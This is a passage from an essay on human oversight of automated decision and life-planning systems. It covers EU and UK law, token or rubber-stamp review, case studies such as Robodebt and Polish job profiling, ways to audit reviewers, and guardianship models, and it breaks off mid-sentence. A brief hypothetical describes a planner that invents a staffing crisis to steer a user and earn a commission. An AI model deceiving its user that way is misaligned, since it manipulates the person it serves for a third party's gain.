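A provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

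Article 14 also names automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human's decision. It is good that the law reflects this research, but awareness may achieve little. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were also warned, and the warning didn't visibly help.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a human "switch" can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but an organisation needs a human "gate" who really judges each case to keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An employment office could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

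Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

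The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22. The European Commission's companion proposal of November 2025 would rewrite the article as a list of cases in which organisations may rely on automated decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use, but lawyers would still have to argue about what "solely" means.

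### An office plans for the nurse

Suppose first that an employment office enrols the nurse, ranks vacancies for her, and cuts her benefit if she refuses the plan. The office decides how to use her data, so the GDPR makes it responsible as the "controller". Losing a benefit plainly meets Article 22's requirement of a significant effect. If the plan were only advice that she could ignore without penalty, the article might not apply.

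The official has signed every plan for three years, but that may not count as involvement in the legal sense. If he reads her file, hears that her mother keeps falling, and can remove the move from the plan before it affects her benefit, the decision is probably his. If he signs 80 plans a day without reading them, European regulators would not count his signature as human involvement. The office would then need one of the three exceptions, which for a public body is usually a law that authorises the automation and protects her interests.

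An employer would have a harder time finding an exception. It could ask the nurse to consent, but regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. It could claim that automation was necessary for her contract, but it would have to explain why a manager couldn't decide. In Britain, the ICO tells employers to either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate or apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

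The planning company may also be responsible. If a hospital draws strongly on the company's score when it rejects the nurse, SCHUFA suggests that the company has itself made an automated decision about her. The judgment concerned contracts, so it fits a hospital's hiring better than a benefits office's decision.

From December 2027, if the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, the company will also have to design it so that people can oversee it, and the office will have to appoint competent overseers. A planner that selects candidates for jobs is very probably high-risk. One that only suggests training courses is harder to classify. Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act, so a British nurse would depend mainly on the data protection rules.

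### The nurse runs the system herself

If the nurse subscribes to the planner privately, nobody, including her, has a general legal duty to check her plan before it takes effect. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires the company to have a person read it.

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual who handles data in a "purely personal or household activity", so the nurse can record her mother's falls and her friends' birthdays without taking on a controller's duties. The AI Act similarly excludes anyone who uses a system in a "personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a deployer, so such a person has no deployer's duties. Looking for a new job presumably counts as personal, even though the job is professional. If she let the planner answer messages from patients or arrange her colleagues' shifts, the exemption would not cover that use.

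These exemptions protect the nurse, not the company. The preamble to the GDPR says that the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for people's household activities. A company that decides how to use her data needs a legal basis for doing so, must keep the data secure and reasonably accurate, and must give her a copy if she asks. If it infers things about her health from her sleep, it will normally need her explicit consent. It will probably also have to assess the risks of such extensive profiling in advance, but that assessment covers the system as a whole, and the company can complete it before the nurse signs up.

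#### Whether the company owes her a human

Article 22 might still give her some claim to a human review. Under the 48-hour veto, the system sends her resignation letter unless she objects, and sending it has legal effects. If the company counts as having made that decision, it would need to show that the automation was necessary for its contract with her or that she explicitly consented to it. It would then have to provide a human reviewer if she asked, but only after the decision, when her hospital might already have the letter.

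The company would answer that she made the decision when she delegated it, and that its software only carried out her instructions. This is a reasonable argument if she told the software to submit her resignation as soon as it found a day post. It is much weaker if she asked it to improve her life and its plan included resigning. SCHUFA doesn't settle the matter, because the score in that case went to a third party, whereas the nurse would be relying on a plan about herself.

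If she has to approve the letter, the company has a better case, since a human has decided. A recruitment manager in Britain who only glanced at a decision at the end of a night shift would not count as meaningfully involved. But the regulators wrote their guidance for organisations and their staff, and it would be odd to tell an adult that consenting to her own resignation was a token gesture. She may therefore lose the rule's protection from a machine's decisions once she taps "approve".

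#### What the AI Act still requires

Article 14 probably doesn't help the private user either. The list of high-risk uses covers software that employers use to select workers, but not software that workers use to choose an employer. A planner could still become high-risk if the company also intends it for a listed use, such as assessing whether the user can repay a loan. If the company sells the same product to employment offices, it might build one version with proper controls for everybody, and the nurse would then get a stop button even though the law didn't require one for her.

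Two other parts of the AI Act apply whatever the level of risk. The company must make sure she knows she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also must not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair her ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The second rule might cover a planner that invented a staffing crisis at her hospital to earn a commission on her move. It is less likely to cover six months of accurate articles about burnout, even if they changed her mind.

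Consumer law adds duties, such as not misleading her about what the planner can do, and some kinds of financial advice need a licence. If the plan goes wrong, she could sue for breach of contract. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, would be less useful because they allow claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a gap in her pension.

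## How oversight becomes a formality

An employment office can meet every legal requirement when it starts using a planning system and still have worthless human oversight three years later. It appoints a trained official who can reject plans, and at first he rejects quite a few. As he gets more plans to read, he has less time for each and gradually stops finding anything wrong. He keeps the same job title, and the office still says on its website that a human reviews every plan.

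Token oversight is human involvement that exists on paper but doesn't change decisions that ought to be changed. Researchers use easily confused names for it and for several things that tend to accompany it.

### Five related ideas

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for a system that would be fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps its decisions. In one of his examples, moderators reviewing posts for Facebook typically get a few seconds for each. In another, border police search the passengers an algorithm picks out. An officer may in theory let a passenger go, but Wagner thinks this very unlikely, partly because the police use each search to test whether the algorithm works.

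Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Reviewers may have little time, poor qualifications, little support or incomplete information. They may have to adapt to a system that should have been designed to suit them, and they may lack the authority to change decisions or hardly ever use it. Wagner also counts heavy legal liability as a sign, because an organisation that makes reviewers liable for decisions they barely control may have put them there to take the blame.

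*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to human overseers when something goes wrong. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest the system absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the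 operators made things worse, but objects that they took the blame while the people who had designed the control room and put off the repairs largely escaped it.

These operators overrode the automatic system, with disastrous results, so they weren't rubber stamps. A person can therefore become a moral crumple zone without quasi-automation, and an official who rubber-stamps plans never becomes one if the plans all turn out well.

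Organisations sometimes include a human for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that policymakers might want a human to fill. Besides correcting mistakes, the human might take over when a system fails, give reasons for decisions, take responsibility, slow the process down, help users deal with the system, or serve as proof that somebody has done something. The human might also be there to preserve a job (a "warm body" role) or to protect the dignity of the people affected (a "dignitary" role).

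An official who never changes a plan could still be filling the warm body role, which exists to preserve a human job, so it would be unfair to call him a failure without knowing why he was there. Crootof and colleagues point out that policymakers rarely specify what role the human is meant to fill. This becomes a problem when an office keeps him on to save his job but tells the nurse that he is there to find mistakes in her plan.

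Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for misleading claims that a system has a human in the loop. They model it on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how clean their products are. They suggest asking whether the human helped to train the system or took part in the decision, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If the human has no evident effect on the decision, they think the claim is probably humanwashing.

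Green argues that laws requiring human oversight legitimise flawed algorithms by making policymakers and the public feel safe, and that they shift responsibility from agency heads and vendors to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives may well have been careless, but someone else chose to give them the system.

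Green concludes from cases like this that people should improve or stop using an algorithm they don't trust to decide without frequent corrections. This goes too far as a general principle, because it is reasonable to let a learner who can't yet drive alone drive with an instructor who has a brake pedal. Green's argument depends on his evidence that human overseers usually can't step in the way the instructor can.

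The nurse's employment office could provide an example of all five.

| Idea | What it concerns | At the employment office |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-automation | Who really decides | The official signs 80 plans a day without reading them |
| Moral crumple zone | Who takes the blame | The office disciplines him for a pension gap that his screen didn't show |
| Warm body and dignitary roles | Why the human is there | The office wants to save his job, or to give clients a person to talk to |
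| Humanwashing | What people say about the system | The website promises that an expert reviews every plan |
| Green's charge | What the rules allow | A ministry permits a planner with known faults because someone signs each plan |

### How the objections stop

An official can stop objecting without anyone telling him to, because objections take time he no longer has. Suppose he works seven hours and receives 20 plans a day. He needs 15 minutes to read a plan properly, and two of the 20 usually deserve an objection. Each objection takes another hour, because he has to ring the pension scheme, write down his reasons and explain himself to his manager. Reading takes five hours and objecting takes two, so he has just enough time to do the job.

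The office then doubles his caseload to 40 plans. Reading them all properly would take ten hours. If he keeps objecting to one plan in ten, the four objections take four hours and leave him four and a half minutes to read each plan. If he never objects, he has more than ten minutes for each. He can therefore read more carefully by objecting less, and he would notice this by the end of the first week.

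Objecting to a plan can damage a reviewer's standing. If they block a plan and turn out to be wrong, the client may lose a job offer, and their manager will soon hear about it. If they approve a plan with a pension gap, the client may not notice for thirty years. Objections also draw attention to the reviewer in a way that routine approvals don't. Some organisations make this worse by measuring how often reviewers agree with the system. Wagner describes content moderators who make quick decisions, which another algorithm then checks for validity and consistency.

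So the official begins to object only when a plan is obviously terrible, and his objections fall from one plan in ten to one in a hundred. His manager reports that the office's own expert agrees with the system 99% of the time, which sounds like proof that the system works and a good reason to give him 80 plans a day.

The decline can affect the system as well as the official. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that organisations may neglect to test a system because they assume human operators will catch its defects. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The providers relied on doctors to notice the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge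 the system. At the employment office, when the official lets an error through, nobody reports it to the planning company.

A manager may have reasons to keep the official even if he suspects that the review is useless. Goldenfein argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that organisations use human oversight as a management tool, to balance efficiency against legal compliance and to distribute liability.

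There is evidence for separate steps in this decline, but the whole sequence is harder to document. Doing so would take years of records from one office, including how many plans were really defective. Without that count, a fall in objections could also mean that the system had improved.

### Four public systems

#### School grades in England

Some checks are formalities from the start. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Teachers may predict too generously, so this figure doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate. But an unusually good student at a school with poor past results had reason to be angry, because the grade depended partly on how earlier students had done.

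Ofqual had an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these experts had understanding without power. Students, who had no official role in checking the algorithm, changed the outcome by protesting. Within days, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades and used the teachers' assessments.

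#### Suspects in Durham

In 2017 the police in Durham, in northern England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool's ratings, and observers worried that they were in effect leaving the decision to the tool.

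This is the weakest of the four cases. The EDPS calls the officers' behaviour a classic example of automation bias, but does not say how often they disagreed with HART or what they did when it was wrong.

#### Jobseekers in Poland

Polish employment offices used a system much closer to life planning. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they got. Advisers could change it, but a trainer warned staff not to correct the profiles. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported that advisers changed the category in fewer than one case in 100.

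The advisers were overworked and badly trained, and had no clear guidance on when to override the system. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Where managers prohibited overrides, the low override rate showed only that staff obeyed them, but a minister could still have presented the overall figure as 99% agreement between experts and machine.

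The Polish case therefore shows several steps of the decline at once: heavy caseloads, objections that damaged a person's standing, and very few objections. It doesn't show that the advisers were careful reviewers at first and got worse, because they may never have had the chance to review anything properly.

#### Welfare debts in Australia

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice.

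The best-known fault was that the software often spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year, even though benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting that she was earning nothing. The software would calculate her income as $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she was out of work, and treat her reports as false.

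A reviewer could have found the mistake by asking when she had worked. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Unlike the Ofqual advisers, these employees had the formal power to stop an individual error, but the targets gave them a strong reason not to look for one. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts.

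### Why a human presence reassures people

None of these humans changed much, but people generally feel better when a human is involved. Wagner notes that the driver of a self-driving car needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control, and 30 to 40 seconds to control it adequately. That is far too slow for most emergencies. He argues that the driver is there to reassure the public that someone is looking after their safety, and to be liable after an accident.

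It is reasonable to find a human decision-maker reassuring. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States about algorithms that make decisions, for instance on credit or job applications. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks, but saw it as a rigid follower of criteria that was largely incapable of morally complex judgements. They valued "negotiability", the paper's term for being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. Sixty people can't represent four countries, but most readers will recognise the wish for this flexibility. The nurse, for example, can tell an official that her mother keeps falling, even if the form has no place for that information.

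Her trust in the official therefore comes from experience. She has met many officials who could make an exception, and she can't see that this one can't. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) call this "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of something, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. One of their examples is a clerk at an American vehicle office who refuses a digital insurance card because the rules demand paper. Seeing a person at the desk, a driver might think a good argument could work, but the clerk has no authority to accept one.

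Experiments support the idea that people judge decisions differently when a human takes part. In one by Min Kyung Lee, which Green cites, people read about workplace decisions attributed to either an algorithm or a manager. They thought the algorithm was as fair as the manager at assigning and scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. For those decisions, they also trusted the algorithm less and reported more negative feelings about it. But Lee compared a human with an algorithm, so her experiment doesn't show what happens when a human signs the algorithm's decision.

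Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman asked people to rate short descriptions of decisions. Crootof and colleagues report that, in this study, a decision seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Martin and Waldman also found that having a human in the loop made an algorithm's decisions seem more legitimate, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. So an organisation with a bad algorithm may be able to improve its reputation by adding a human, without correcting anything.

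Participants in both experiments judged imaginary decisions about other people. Someone who has just lost her benefit might care more about getting the money back than about whether a human signed the letter. Neither experiment shows how people would react if they learned that the human had no power, and their reassurance might then turn into anger.

### A hearing without power

A person who can't change a decision may still be worth talking to. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think there can be good reasons to have a human deliver important news, even if the human only passes it on. They mention an American family who were upset when a human doctor used a video screen on a hospital robot to tell a patient that he was dying. The family objected to how the news was delivered, not to the prognosis.

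Experimental evidence also supports the value of a hearing. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a target for a piece of work. Some students could give their opinion before the target was fixed, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. People seem to value being heard partly as a sign of respect, not only as a way to get what they want.

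The best defence of an official who can't change the nurse's plan is that he can still help her. He can let her explain why the move frightens her, tell her in ordinary words what the plan involves, and notice that she is close to tears. If the office removed him because he never corrects anything, she would lose that help, and her plan would be no better.

A sympathetic official who cannot change a decision can mislead the person it affects. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues warn that people who think a human is involved may believe they have more opportunities for intervention than they do. Suppose a nurse has 30 days to appeal against losing her benefit. She explains herself to an official at three meetings, and because he nods and takes notes, she leaves each one thinking he will see what he can do. By the time she learns that he could do nothing, she has missed the deadline. A computer-generated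 letter would have hurt her feelings, but she might have seen a lawyer after reading it.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that a false appearance of human control also makes it harder for citizens to debate automation at all. If people think that officials decide who keeps a benefit, they are unlikely to ask whether a computer should be making that decision.

Both sides could accept an official who says at the start, "I can't change this decision, but I can explain it and help you appeal." The students in the 1990 experiment valued a hearing even when it came too late to change anything, so people may still benefit from being heard by an official who admits this. The benefit might be smaller, since the students who spoke in time to affect the decision were more satisfied. To provide the full benefit, an office has to give the official some power to change decisions.

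### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

The obvious test of whether an official's oversight is a formality is how often they disagree with the system. Wagner says that someone who very rarely disagrees with the machine is highly likely to lack real agency. Official guidance in Europe and Britain takes a similar view. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how genuine their judgement was, but accepts that it may reflect justified trust.

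It could easily be either. Suppose four officials each review 1,000 plans.

| Official | Defective plans | Plans rejected | Defective plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 50 (5%) | 45 |
| Boris | 50 | 50 (5%) | 2 or 3 |
| Clara | 5 | 5 (0.5%) | 5 |
| Daniel | 50 | 5 (0.5%) | 0 |

How often a reviewer overrides the system does not show how well they review its plans. An excellent reviewer can have the same override rate as one who rejects every twentieth plan without reading it. Similarly, a reviewer who stops every defective plan can have the same rate as one who objects only when the system misspells a client's name.

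A minimum rejection rate would make things worse. If a regulator required officials to reject at least 3% of plans, Boris would pass and Clara would fail. Clara could comply by rejecting 25 sound plans, which would make her look independent, but some of her clients would lose good jobs. Green objects to the demand for regular overrides for a related reason. Since people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms, he thinks a high override rate can give the appearance of quality control without providing it.

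The rejection rate becomes useful once someone knows how many plans are defective. If an independent audit finds that 5% of the system's plans are bad and an official rejects only 0.5%, he must be missing at least nine in ten of the bad ones, even if every rejection is right. That would be enough to identify Daniel as a problem, but not to distinguish Anna from Boris.

### Better tests

#### Planted errors

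Planted errors could give an official practice, and they are also the most direct way to test him. Airport security already uses them in Threat Image Projection. The software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether he spotted them. If the employment office planted errors in the plans of invented clients, Anna would catch most of them and Boris about one in 20.

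The office would need many planted plans. If an official catches 14 errors out of 20, his score is 70%, but at the usual 95% confidence level his true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the office always plants a wrong pension rule, officials will learn to check the pension rule and may overlook a missing vacancy. The office should also include invented plans without errors, or an official could get a perfect score by rejecting every plan.

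#### Time per case

The system can record how long each plan stays open on an official's screen. If he approves a 30-page plan in 40 seconds, he hasn't read it. This test is easy to run and hard to dispute, but it can't prove that a longer review was a real check, because the plan may have stayed open while he had lunch or checked the wrong things.

It would help to check how much time the reviewer spends on different plans. Someone who is actually reviewing plans should usually spend longer on one that moves a client to another city than on one that suggests an evening course. If he takes 40 seconds for both, the office should ask why.

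#### What happens to people who object

An auditor should also check how many objections managers reversed, how long each objection took, and whether the officials who object most get worse appraisals or heavier caseloads. The auditor should read the training materials and talk to staff without their managers present. In Poland, one conversation with an adviser whose manager had banned overrides would have explained more than the national override rate.

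A bad result here is informative even if officials do well on planted errors. They may know that the planted plans are safe to reject, because nobody gets into trouble for failing an invented client. If the manager praises officials for rejecting planted plans but is annoyed when they object to real ones, an official could do very well in the test and still be useless at overseeing real plans.

#### Decisions with and without review

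The last test is whether clients are better off because the official is there. Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, provides a rough example. The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many people rarely checked, charged those who didn't answer, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed.

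The reviewers seem to have made a large difference, though the cases they reviewed may have been different to begin with, for instance if they included more people who had answered the questionnaire. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud decision. But 440 false accusations in every 1,000 is still far too many, and having a human in every case could easily have made the problem look solved.

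A fair comparison needs similar cases, and the simplest way to get them is to choose at random which plans the official reviews. An office can hardly do that with resignation letters, because some clients would go without the protection of a review. It could instead take a random sample of 200 plans and have independent experts examine each one as the system wrote it and as the official left it. The experts could correct any remaining errors before a plan took effect, so nobody would be worse off for being in the sample.

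The experts should count the faults the official introduced as well as those he removed. If his review reduces the number of defective plans from 20 to 19 but also blocks six good ones, it is a formality that does some harm, even if he spends a long time on each plan and is kind to the nurse.

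## What institution a working check would need

If an employment office replaces an official who misses most of the bad plans, his successor will still get 80 plans a day and a manager who wants them approved quickly. To get a better result, the office would have to change how it chooses its planning system, how it treats its reviewers and who checks them. Green proposes starting with the choice of system. Under his approach, which he calls institutional oversight, people examine whether and how an organisation may use an algorithm before anyone reviews individual decisions.

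### Approval before use

Under Green's proposal, a government agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first write a report that justifies using the algorithm at all and then explains how people would work with it.

Some uses would fail immediately because they cross a "red line", meaning they are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Green mentions police facial recognition, which critics want banned outright. For other uses, the agency would consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion if staff have to balance conflicting goals in cases that nobody could classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development process. The tests should be stricter when the stakes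 are higher.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mostly or entirely | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely |

Where people decide "mostly or entirely", Green would let the algorithm help only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

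Different parts of a life plan need different amounts of discretion. Working out what a two-year pension pause would cost the nurse needs almost none, so a well-tested program could do it alone, whereas deciding whether she should leave her friends needs a great deal. An office that followed Green's scheme would have to justify each part of the planner separately, and might get approval for the pension calculator but not for the rest.

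The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. Without that evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight doesn't work. Green suggests testing lay people in a laboratory first, because this is quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that the algorithm would improve decisions and that staff could perform the checks expected of them. Afterwards it would keep collecting data, such as whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

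An employment office could plant pension errors to test whether its check catches them, but it could not use this method to test the check on whether a client should move. The office should state this limit in its report, or a good score on pensions will make the whole planner look proven.

In Green's second stage, the agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. He takes one model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and accepts or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency announces a planned rule, takes comments from the public and explains how the final rule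 responds to them.

The main advantage is that the people who chose the system have to defend it, so they can't easily blame an official later. Green also points out that even perfect reviewers couldn't make an unjust algorithm acceptable, and might make such an algorithm harder to oppose. But a vote is a poor way to find mistakes in a planner. Most voters will never use an employment office, and a council could approve a bad system because it expects to save money.

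The proposal also covers only governments. If the nurse buys a planner herself, a public vote on whether she may use it would be an odd way to protect her independence. A better check would be a safety test before sale, like those for cars and medicines, with the company paying for the evidence.

### Designing for distrust

An office could pass all of this in January and still have exhausted reviewers by June. The EDPS therefore recommends "institutionalised distrust", an idea the legal scholar Johann Laux draws from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because its institutions don't rely on officials being good. Elections limit how long ministers stay in office, and courts can overrule them. Laux would likewise design human overseers' jobs on the assumption that some will be incompetent, biased or self-interested.

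He proposes six principles. Organisations should justify the system and its oversight, and overseers should serve limited terms. More than one person should take part in decisions, and no institution should have too wide a mandate. People should be able to challenge the oversight in court. Organisations should disclose how the oversight works, including how well the overseers do in tests and whether they use AI themselves.

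Some of these principles conflict. If auditors rotate every two years, they have less time to become friendly with the company, but they may leave just as they have learned to read its logs. Members of a group may also reinforce one another's errors instead of correcting them.

The EDPS describes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks a decision. The second reviewer can examine the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. Working separately seems better for life plans, since someone who sees a colleague's approval may stop looking for problems. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of defective plans and wrongly objects to 3% of sound ones. If their errors were unrelated, and one objection were enough to hold a plan, together they would catch 64% of defective plans and object to about 6% of sound ones. If neither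 knew the pension rules, the second reviewer would add much less, and the office would still pay two salaries. The EDPS also warns that institutionalised distrust may fail if the whole organisation has biased norms, because the reviewers will then probably agree.

The EDPS also wants reviewers to have stable contracts, fair wages, healthy hours and enough time for each decision. Their training should include examples of the system's failures and guidance on what counts as a good decision when there is no objectively right answer. They must also be able to override the system without fearing for their jobs.

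Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations should move reviewers between work with AI and the same work without it, so that they keep their skills. A careers adviser might plan with clients unaided on Mondays and review the system's plans on Tuesdays. They also want organisations to replace volume targets with rewards for careful checking. These suggestions are sensible, but they come mostly from research on other jobs, and nobody has tested them in life planning.

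### Five existing models

Societies already supervise people who run parts of other people's lives. Five of these arrangements could serve as models for supervising an automated planner, though each varies from place to place.

| Model | Who appoints the overseer | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can stop | Who checks the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-supervised guardianship | The state, which provides the judge | The guardian's reports, and problems that others raise | The guardian's powers, or the whole guardianship | Higher courts and sometimes state auditors |
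| Licensed sign-off | Usually the clinic or company that employs the professional | The client and the draft plan | A plan, before anyone uses it | A licensing body |
| Fiduciary duty on the provider | Nobody in advance; a court hears any claim | Evidence from a lawsuit or investigation | Usually little until harm has occurred or is close | Higher courts |
| Ombudsman | A public body or an industry scheme | Complaints and the files behind them | Often nothing, though some can order compensation | Parliament, a board or the courts |
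| Outside auditor | Often the company under audit | Records of many plans | Usually nothing unless a regulator acts | A professional regulator |

A guardian is in the planner's position, and the court is the overseer. The judge can stop almost anything but may know only what the guardian writes down.

Under licensed sign-off, a professional reviews the software's plan before the client receives it. In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients. If AI drafts a treatment plan, a licensed professional has to review and approve it, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists also have a strong personal reason to review carefully, because they can lose their licences. But no single profession covers pensions, housing and whether to live near family. A company might also avoid such a law by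 calling its product coaching.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty, such as a trustee's, to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding people's personal data should owe them similar duties. In life planning, this would directly address the commission that the recruitment agency pays for every nurse who moves. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that these companies' directors also owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on treating users badly. The nurse would also have to find out about the commission before she could sue over it.

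An ombudsman is cheaper for a user than a court and can learn from patterns in the complaints, but only hears about harm that somebody has noticed. A user won't complain about a daytime job that the system never showed her. An auditor who compared many plans could find the omission. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to understate it.

An effective institution would probably need to review thousands of plans, as an auditor would, and have a judge's power to stop any one of them. A fiduciary duty could help with conflicts of interest without anyone having to read each plan.

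### How well courts supervise guardians

Guardianship is the oldest of these checks on someone who plans another person's life, and it gives the overseer unusually strong powers. If formal authority were enough, guardianship should work well.

In Minnesota, a court can appoint a guardian only if clear and convincing evidence shows that an adult lacks the capacity to make personal decisions, and only if less restrictive help would not meet the person's needs. The guardian may then decide where the person lives and what medical care they receive, and has to report to the court every year. A conservator has the equivalent role for the person's finances.

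The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) concluded that the state's oversight was inadequate. It drew on court files from 62 cases, 245 complaints and a survey answered by 133 judicial officers. In the cases reviewed, guardians often missed deadlines for reports and notices but faced few consequences. Courts relied heavily on other people, including those under guardianship, to report problems.

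The courts didn't have reliable statewide data on who had a guardian. Guardians weren't required to have any training, and some judicial officers said they didn't always know how to carry out key tasks. The complaints process was a pilot project that depended on a grant and had a backlog.

Other evidence suggests that Minnesota isn't unusual. *Guardianships* (2004), by GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that state laws provided for court oversight but courts' procedures varied. Hurme and Robinson (2022) found that the variation persisted, with some courts monitoring guardians closely and others reacting only to egregious cases.

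*Guardianship Monitoring*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), cites a survey of judges and administrators that called monitoring "generally inadequate". The problems included too few staff and no way for them to monitor people's health and well-being. NCSC's *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* describes effective monitoring as a continuing challenge. The Miami Herald reported that the Florida agency that oversees guardians accepted many of the state auditor's criticisms.

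This evidence is mostly about procedure. The Minnesota evaluators did not judge individual guardians' decisions, so they can't tell us how many people were harmed. Some people told them that guardians arranged medical care and spoke up for them, while others said guardians ignored their wishes or obstructed their care. A late report doesn't prove that a guardian did a bad job, but a court can't find out whether the guardian did if it doesn't read the report.

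The courts usually had enough power, but they lacked staff, training and information, and didn't always use the power they had. Software could solve part of this, since an automated planner can record every action and never file a report late. But it would also produce far more for someone to read than a guardian's yearly report.

It can also be unclear who should do the reading. Minnesota's courts agreed with many of the findings, but replied that some of the work was not their job unless the legislature assigned it to them, and that some recommendations would need more money. The evaluators wanted a central body with defined duties. Anyone who sets up an overseer for life-planning systems should settle who does the work and how it is funded before the first complaint arrives.

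### A conservatorship over everyone

Guardianship begins with a finding that a person cannot decide for themselves. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines that something similar could happen to all of humanity. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of human tasks, really acts in people's interests.

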